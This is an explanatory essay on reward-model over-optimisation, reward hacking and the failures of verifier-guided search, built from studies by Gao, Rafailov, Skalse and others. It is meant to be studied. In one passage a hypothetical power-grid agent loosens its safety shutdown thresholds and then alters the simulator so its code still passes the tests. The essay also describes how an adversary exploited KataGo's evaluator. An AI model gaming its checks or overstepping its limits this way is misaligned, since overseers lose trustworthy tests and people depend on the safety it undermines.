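Best-of-n has an exact formula. Take an attempt that scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write. It wins if one of the n samples is this attempt and the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning attempts. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, so if no two attempts tie,

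KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The pressure grows slowly with n. It reaches 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and 10 at 60,000.

The formula doesn't include the evaluator's accuracy, so keeping the longest of 16 attempts moves the policy as far as keeping the best one, but in a different direction.

The KL divergence produced by training has no such formula, so researchers estimate it by sampling from the trained policy and averaging the log-ratio of its probabilities to the starting policy's. A single habit can account for much of the divergence. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its answers by praising the question, and training raises this to 100% but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the same as for best-of-270.

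### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an evaluator's score is the attempt's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 16 attempts averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

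For an attempt with a given score, the expected quality is

score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here, the winner's score of 2.5 is made up, on average, of 1.25 true quality and 1.25 error. An attempt is more likely to win if the error raises its score, even though the evaluator isn't biased towards any attempt in advance.

This selection bias makes the score misleading, but it doesn't make selection harmful. With 1,000 samples, the winner has an average score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29, and quality is still rising as samples are added. If the error variance were three times the quality variance, the winner's true quality would average only a quarter of its score, but more samples would still help.

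### What makes true quality fall

Normal distributions have thin tails, which means that extreme values are very rare. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and the winner's quality drifts back towards the average. In a simple version of this, the evaluator is the same as before, except that it gives its maximum score to one attempt in a thousand regardless of quality:

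| Samples | True quality of the winner, normal errors only | With one undeserved top score per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

A test with 16 samples would hardly detect the fault, and at 100 samples the evaluator still looks useful. At 5,000, the sample almost always includes an undeserved top score, and selection no longer improves quality because these scores go to attempts of average quality. Quality would fall below average if the evaluator overscored bad attempts the most, such as medical answers that are confident and wrong.

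Optimisation can also steer the policy towards the evaluator's errors. Best-of-n multiplies an attempt's probability by at most n, so a trick that the policy uses once in a million attempts is still rare after selecting the best of 100. Training can make the same trick routine, because each success makes the next one more likely.

These mechanisms are versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied them to reward models:

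- Regressional: the score is quality plus noise, and selection picks up some of the noise, as in the calculation for best-of-16.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches attempts unlike those in the evaluator's training data, where the relationship between score and quality breaks down. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, but an evaluator may go on rewarding length beyond it.
- Causal: the evaluator rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
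- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the evaluator.

Regressional errors of the normal kind can't make quality fall, so a fall is evidence of heavier-tailed errors or one of the other types.

### The founding experiment

Measuring the gap between score and quality requires trusted scores for a very large number of attempts. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference, which avoided the cost of human labels. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary user instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the reference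 model.

The reference score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in reference score, the fitted curves were

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gain starts and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is βd.

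With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n near 147. By d = 4 the gain is back to zero. With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks near d = 20, or about 400 nats. The two methods have different constants in practice, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. They therefore warn against using KL to compare optimisation pressure across methods. When they plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

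The best-of-n curve, whose form was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better. The two policies' reference scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and reference scores was about the same for both.

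Individual results vary a lot around the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the reference scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the reference scored it at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about potholes highest, and the reference scored it at 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge.

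Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal errors. They expect that none of it was adversarial, because their models were too weak, and so they advise caution in applying the curves to stronger models. The reference was itself a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment measures how far the proxies departed from that model but doesn't measure any gap between the model and what people wanted.

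### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how strongly each method kept the policy close to its starting point, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

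With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies with the loosest KL limits peaked after seeing a quarter of the training data. Over-optimisation can therefore begin before the policy has seen any comparison twice, so memorising the data doesn't fully explain it.

The methods differ in how they treat m, the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses:

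| Method | Loss | Effect once m exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln [1/(1 + e^−m)] | Keeps pushing m up |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops pushing |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pushes m back down |

IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. DPO and SLiC performed about equally, even though SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin, so this limit was apparently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

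Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the starting policy treats alike. The data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and no comparisons involving C. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, so a policy that gives 49% to each and 2% to C has the same loss as one that gives 1% to each and 98% to C. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

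Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The results are therefore good evidence for the rise and fall but not for the exact formula. Penalising length didn't prevent the fall, so length was only one of the features the policies exploited.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

More comparisons should make a reward model safer to optimise against, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

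√min(log M, K)

The proof sets two separate ceilings on expected quality, assuming that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that knows nothing about quality gets the average. A policy K nats away from that one can raise expected quality by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge. For best-of-16, where K = 1.84, this ceiling is 1.92σ, and selecting with a perfect evaluator would raise expected quality by 1.77σ.

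The number of comparisons sets the other ceiling. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, because qualities are independent, provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the highest-quality response among about 2pM candidates. This limits quality to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the ceiling from the data is 3.58σ, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 3.77σ. Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the ceilings. It ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then picks a highly ranked response that suits the prompt. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of pM.

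The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest reference score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

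The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore strong. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M alone explained 99.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, though it was for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

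The assumption of independent quality is harder to accept than the assumption of normality. The reference scores were somewhat skewed in four prompts the researchers examined, but the formula still fitted the overall results. But under independence, comparing two proofs gives no information about a third with the same error, and reward models are useful because they generalise from such comparisons. The theory accounts for generalisation only through p, which nobody has measured.

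The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. The procedure in its proof scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. With such scores, the expected true gain equals the expected gain in score, so a larger KL budget may not help, but it never lowers expected quality. In the best-of-16 example, this procedure would halve every score, which corrects the prediction from 2.5 to 1.25 without changing which response is selected. Quality falls with real reward models because they give some responses higher scores than the data justify.

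### Does every imperfect proxy eventually fail?

A common argument holds that any imperfect proxy must fail under enough optimisation pressure. It depends on three claims that each need separate support: the proxy ranks some policies wrongly, strong optimisation finds those policies, and the result is worse than not optimising at all.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a version of the claim about wrong rankings. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. A proxy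 that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

Allowing policies to make random choices can cause a proxy to rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy, which ignores the kitchen, gives the attic policy 1 and the other policy 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues show that when all random policies are available, some pair is always in the wrong order unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights point in different directions, a small change in the policy can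 raise one sum and lower the other. This can happen even among policies with nearly the highest possible proxy score.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Language models sample their words at random, so the negative result is more relevant to them, although its proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. But a single misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the two policies differ by a millionth of a point or no training run would produce them.

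So it doesn't follow that optimisation will find the wrongly ranked policies, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They consider policies with a low proxy score and a high true value mostly harmless, because optimisation is unlikely to come across them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change.

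The claim that optimising will give a worse result than not optimising needs a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the base policy, and defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below that policy's level. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that nobody would have chosen. By this definition, a policy can be past its peak true reward without reward hacking. In the example with undeserved top scores, best-of-1,000 gives lower quality than best-of-100, so it is over-optimised, but its quality is still 0.84 higher than with no selection.

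Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which an optimised policy does end up below an acceptable level. An agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it in advance. The theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe:

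information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, V₀)

V† is the lowest acceptable true value. V₀ is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for its variation. The KL term measures the divergence between two weighted coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and V₀. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any single outcome. p matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify many acceptable ones.

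Suppose V† is 0.5, V₀ is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL term is 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The verdict in a comparison carries at most one bit, so if all the information came from verdicts, the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is a lot of comparisons, but only about 300 kilobytes of information. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be much larger, because specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured for a real system.

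The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but learning about one group still gives no information about another. A pretrained language model can do better, since it has learned from human text that many different kinds of outcome are bad for similar reasons. The proof does not cover objectives that the designer keeps correcting, a case that Marklund and colleagues leave open.

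The result applies most naturally to agents that act in the world. In one example, an agent that manages software for a power grid gets a higher reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Doing nothing would have been much safer. For a model that only writes informal proofs, a random text and a text optimised for an arbitrary score are about equally useless. Misdirected optimisation is then no worse than inaction, so the theorem implies little about such a model.

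So the general argument does not prove its claim for every proxy, but it is much more plausible when the proxy is fixed, the optimiser is very capable and the environment has many unforeseen outcomes. Even then, the same paper shows that limited optimisation can help. Under mild conditions, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that improve on the best policy available without information.

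### Limiting the pressure

A common way to limit optimisation pressure is to reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the proxy score but not the reference score at a given KL divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the study from Meta and Yale, a KL penalty also failed to stop policies trained against non-reasoning judges from collapsing.

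Early stopping can preserve most of the attainable gain if developers know when to stop. With the invented constants, stopping best-of-n at d = 1.5 or d = 2.5 instead of at the peak, d = 2, still gives 94% of the peak gain. But the peak's location depends on the evaluator, so developers still need a reference score or a signal such as the self-internalization gap to find it.

Another option is to retrain the evaluator on fresh labels during the run. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that dividing a reinforcement learning run of length d into k equal parts, with a new evaluator for each, adds βd ln k to the final gain. With β = 0.25 and d = 20, retraining once, halfway through, would raise the gain from 5 to 8.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new evaluator is as good as the last and that the distances add up.

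Ensembles reduce evaluator error without reducing optimisation pressure. Suppose four evaluators like the one in the best-of-16 example score every attempt, and the program picks the attempt with the highest average score. If their errors are independent, the winner's true quality rises from 1.25 to 1.58, close to the 1.77 that a perfect evaluator would achieve. If half of each evaluator's error variance is common to all four, it rises only to 1.39, and adding more such evaluators cannot raise it above 1.44. Evaluators that share training data or a base model are likely to share errors.

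Pessimistic selection goes further by penalising disagreement, for example by using the lowest score instead of the average. If three evaluators give one attempt 8, 8 and 7 and another 10, 10 and 4, the second has the higher average, but selection by lowest score picks the first. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste, Eisenstein, Huang and their colleagues as evidence that ensembles and pessimism can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. The title of the 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues includes the caveat that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also report that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough.

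Pessimism, or taking the lowest score from several evaluators, works best against rare, extreme errors that the evaluators don't share. If each of four evaluators independently gives an undeserved top score to one attempt in a thousand, all four will do so for only one attempt in a trillion. But if all four make this error on the same attempts, the lowest score is as wrong as the highest. Pessimism also penalises a good but unusual attempt if even one evaluator underrates it.

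## How search multiplies an evaluator's errors

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step an evaluator keeps a sound line of reasoning with probability 0.95. If its mistakes are independent, the line survives all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An equally accurate evaluator that judged only the finished solution would keep it 95% of the time. Raising the per-step probability to 0.99 increases survival over 20 steps to 82%, but survival over 100 steps is still only 37%.

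Real errors are rarely independent. An evaluator that wrongly rejects one method but judges everything else correctly will reject that method at the first step and do no further damage. A search may also have several sound lines of reasoning and need only one. But the selection bias in a single choice recurs at every step, and a beam search never recovers a line it has discarded.

### How a small bias grows with length

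An evaluator can also distort the results without rejecting anything sound. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with strings that are H letters long. The policy picks a, b or c at random for each letter, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The search should produce every correct string equally often. It picks each letter with probability proportional to the policy's probability times the evaluator's score for the resulting string, which achieves this goal if the evaluator is an exact value function.

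Now suppose the evaluator overrates every string that ends in *a* by a small fraction ε, say 10%. The search then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In 100 letters, it writes about 52 *a*'s on average instead of 50, a difference well within the standard deviation of about 5. In 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50. The bias grows in proportion to the length H and the standard deviation in proportion to √H, so the ratio of bias to standard deviation grows as ε√H.

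Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum.

All of these strings are still correct, because the evaluator never accepts a c, but they are less varied, which matters if someone wants many different attempts. In a second example, quality does fall. The policy writes random binary digits and the reward rises with the number of 1s, so about 73% of the digits should be 1s. The evaluator's score arrives one digit late, so it is the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1. The search therefore chooses at random and writes only 50% 1s. The late score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but only a search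 that can go back and change that digit can use this.

### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how such errors affect real searches. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. For each model, they trained a value model on final answers and a process evaluator on the Math-Shepherd labels.

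Yu and colleagues compared beam search with independent sampling from the same policy. The beam search kept b partial solutions at each step and sampled eight continuations of each. Both methods produced b finished solutions per problem, and the researchers measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

With one finished solution, the search guided by the process evaluator led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook the search guided by the value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the search's lead over plain sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath:

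| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process evaluator, 1 solution | Process evaluator, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

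The reversal is much larger on hard problems, where people most want search to help. Leaving a level out of training made the reversal clearly larger for the value model but only slightly larger for the process evaluator. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise in the Math-Shepherd labels made their process evaluator weaker than the value model.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, as though a perfect checker were available to find it. It doesn't measure the accuracy of a chosen answer. Independent solutions also vary more than solutions that share their early steps, so they have an advantage on coverage even if each one is worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that guided search gives a user worse answers. Coverage is the right measure when a checker exists, as for Lean proofs.

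The comparison also favors guided search by allowing it more computation. The search generates about eight steps for every one it keeps, so it produces roughly eight times as much text for the same number of finished solutions. Some of its early lead comes from this extra computation, and plain sampling would overtake it sooner if both used the same amount.

Yu and colleagues examined the problems that the value-model search failed to solve when it kept 8 of 64 candidates per step. They completed each candidate several times and called it sound if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problems, the search had sound candidates at some step but discarded them all. This usually happened at steps where few candidates were sound. In the other failures, the policy did not produce a sound candidate.

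This test probably overstates the share of failures caused by the evaluator. On MATH, 64 candidates with 16 completions each give 1,024 chances to reach the right answer. If completions from a set with no sound path still reached the right answer once in 1,000 tries, by luck or by correcting a mistake, the test would count that set as containing a sound path 64% of the time. But the finding fits another result that doesn't depend on this definition. With b fixed at 8, sampling more candidates per step didn't improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

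### When the chosen answer gets worse

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared best-of-8 with tree search on 23 sets of problems, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching process evaluator. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search up to 71.9% and MCTS 71.2%. These differences weren't significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, averaged only 46.0%.

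The evaluator was less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a solution that starts correctly can still reach a wrong answer. Tree search relies on the early scores, while best-of-n can ignore them. The study covers only one policy and one evaluator.

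Results were worse when the evaluator had to judge subjects it wasn't trained on. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a process evaluator trained on mathematics to guide a beam search with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. On MATH, the search got 77.4% right, compared with 70.6% for a single attempt. On the science questions in ScienceQA, it got 44.8%, against 56.0%. The search also did worse than a single attempt on common-sense questions and logic puzzles.

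A smaller test used 100 problems from each of three sets and increased both the number of lines kept and the number of candidates per line from 1 to 8. Beam search remained competitive on MATH. Its accuracy began to fall at about 3 lines on ScienceQA and at about 5 on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy can also fall with more candidates when an evaluator scores only finished solutions, but the decline appeared only with hundreds of candidates.

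The type of score was partly responsible, because a step that only restates the question can score highly for validity. Fadeeva and colleagues also guided the same beam search with a second model, which estimated value instead of validity, and the search got 64.8% on ScienceQA. They had trained this model on mathematics too, so it was no more familiar with science than the first.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how wide a search should be. They assume that one candidate is right and that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The evaluator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The largest useful number of candidates is then about

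n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

This gives 2 or 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the evaluator justifies a much wider search.

One study compared perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds its own text, with a process evaluator's scores on about 6,000 questions in ten subjects. Choosing steps with low perplexity didn't help any of the three policies tested, and with a beam width of 4 it lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The process evaluator raised the accuracy of all three by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Wider beams can therefore help when the scores are good enough, at least up to the largest width tested.

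The formula itself is less convincing. It marks roughly the point where the highest-scoring wrong candidate tends to outscore the right one. But as with best-of-n, normally distributed errors don't make selection harmful, because the right candidate is still more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one. If the falls with perplexity are real, they suggest that perplexity favoured worse steps, such as fluent but empty ones, though the fall for Llama was only about one and a half times its standard error.

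### Older evidence from games

In the late 1970s Dana Nau found artificial games in which a program chose worse moves when it looked further ahead. He called this effect pathology, and Judea Pearl later analysed its causes. A simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose every position has two legal moves, and a position is won if at least one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that 38% of positions are lost for the player to move, a proportion that these rules keep the same at every level of the tree. The evaluator misjudges one position in ten, at random.

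Without looking ahead, the program misjudges the current position 10% of the time. If it instead evaluates the positions one move ahead and works backwards, it is wrong 11.7% of the time, rising to 14.1% at two moves and 16.0% at three. To recognise a lost position, the program has to judge both of the opponent's resulting positions correctly, so looking ahead gives it more chances to be wrong.

Chess programs nevertheless get stronger when they search deeper. Nau pointed out that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, unlike those in his artificial games. Pearl showed that early endings, such as checkmates, also help because a program can score them without error. In a search over informal proofs, neighbouring partial proofs may also have similar values, but there are no early endings that a program can score without error.

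Even the second protection can fail. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. An improved version of the adversary won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary doesn't play Go well in general. Strong human players learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

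More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo ran 10 million rounds of search per move. The rules of Go exposed the error once the search reached the capture, but by then the ring could not be saved. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training on such attacks, and new adversaries beat all three. A search over lines of reasoning has no opponent looking for the evaluator's errors, but selecting for high scores can still lead the search to those errors.

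### Choosing at random, or judging only finished work

The simplest remedy within a search is to choose candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of being kept. Yu and colleagues made each candidate's probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is its score and T is a constant called the temperature. If two candidates score 0.9 and 0.8, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen over the other when T is 0.1, but only a 50.2% chance when T is 10.

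Yu and colleagues measured how often a selection kept at least one sound candidate when any were available. Random choice improved this by about 2 points on GSM8K and by up to 12 points on the MATH levels left out of training. On MATH, T = 10 worked best, although it makes the choice almost uniform. Following the evaluator's ranking was evidently worse than nearly ignoring its scores, at least for keeping one sound candidate among eight. However, random choice sometimes discards the best candidate even when the evaluator has identified it. The tests covered single selections, not whole searches, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

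Random choice can also help when the evaluator is perfect. In the 20-digit version of a task that Rohatgi and colleagues describe, a binary string starting with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string starting with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise nothing. If a policy writes digits at random, strings starting with 0 earn 1/1,024 on average. A beam search using exact values for this policy therefore drops every string starting with 0, and earns only 1/512, unless its beam is wider than 512. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward earns 1 a third of the time. Beam search fails here because the values give the policy's average reward from each partial string rather than the highest reward reachable from it.

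Another option is to finish a path before judging it. Yu and colleagues completed each candidate once and had the evaluator score the finished solution. This improved selection by about 2 points on GSM8K and MATH and by 6 on the unfamiliar level-4 problems. It worked best when they ignored the score of the unfinished solution. Cinquin and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions and had the best average rank of the tree searches.

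With 64 candidates per step and ten steps, completing every candidate requires generating as much text as nearly 300 full solutions. Best-of-n avoids this extra generation, but it depends on the policy producing a good attempt unaided.

If a trusted but resource-intensive check exists, the evaluator can be limited to ranking finished attempts for checking. Its errors then waste checks but don't produce wrong answers. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) proposes a method that gradually increases both the number of attempts and the number of top-ranked attempts it checks. On problems that the policy could solve, the method used 2.9 times fewer resources in mathematics and 5.5 times fewer in programming than the most economical fixed plan that also always succeeded. The savings depend on higher-scoring attempts being at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring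 ones.

### Going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a search that can undo its own steps. At each point, it randomly deletes the last step or adds a new one. Deleting is weighted by the current text's score. Each possible new step is weighted by the policy's probability of writing it times the resulting text's score.

Suppose the current text scores 0.30, and the policy is equally likely to continue in two ways, which score 0.10 and 0.20. Going back has a weight of 0.30, and the two continuations have weights of half their scores, 0.05 and 0.10, so the search goes back with probability 0.30/0.45, or 67%. With an exact value function, the continuations' scores would average 0.30 and the search would go back half the time. A chance above half means that the current text looks overrated given the scores of its continuations. This is how VGB uses information that arrives late,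 as in the example with binary digits.

Overrating a piece of unfinished text makes the search more likely to enter it, but also more likely to back out of it by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the long run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores of unfinished texts are within a constant factor of the truth, and those of finished texts are exact, the search produces finished texts with the right probabilities, and the errors affect only how long it takes.

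VGB can take much longer than a search that never goes back. For a solution of H steps, that search takes H steps, while VGB's guaranteed running time grows roughly as H³, or H² with a refinement. When the final score is itself an estimate, as it is for an informal proof, VGB still stops errors from building up along the way, under somewhat different assumptions, but it can't correct errors in the final score.

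The experiments with VGB were small, and none of the main ones involved long chains of reasoning. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model writing tests for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than a search without backtracking, but did no better on the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests. Its sentences written without the letter "e" were also more coherent, as rated by GPT-4o-mini.

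### Agreement among samples and duplicate states

Verifier-guided self-consistency (VGSC), a method from Fadeeva and colleagues, combines random choice with a vote. It uses two scores between 0 and 1: V, the probability that a step is valid, and Q, the predicted probability that the solution will end correctly. The policy proposes a step, and the program accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with high scores. The program generates five solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

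The constant α sets how strongly the scores affect which steps the program accepts. If V × Q is 0.54 for one step and 0.30 for another, the first is 1.8 times as likely to be accepted when α is 1, and about 19 times as likely when α is 5. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the average covers five sets of problems. Computation is estimated per MATH problem, in trillions of operations.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average | Computation |
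|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 attempts | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 45 |
| 25 attempts, votes weighted by score | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 253 |
| Beam search using V | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 339 |
| The same, with a vote over the final beam | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 340 |
| Beam search using Q, with a vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 217 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 290 |

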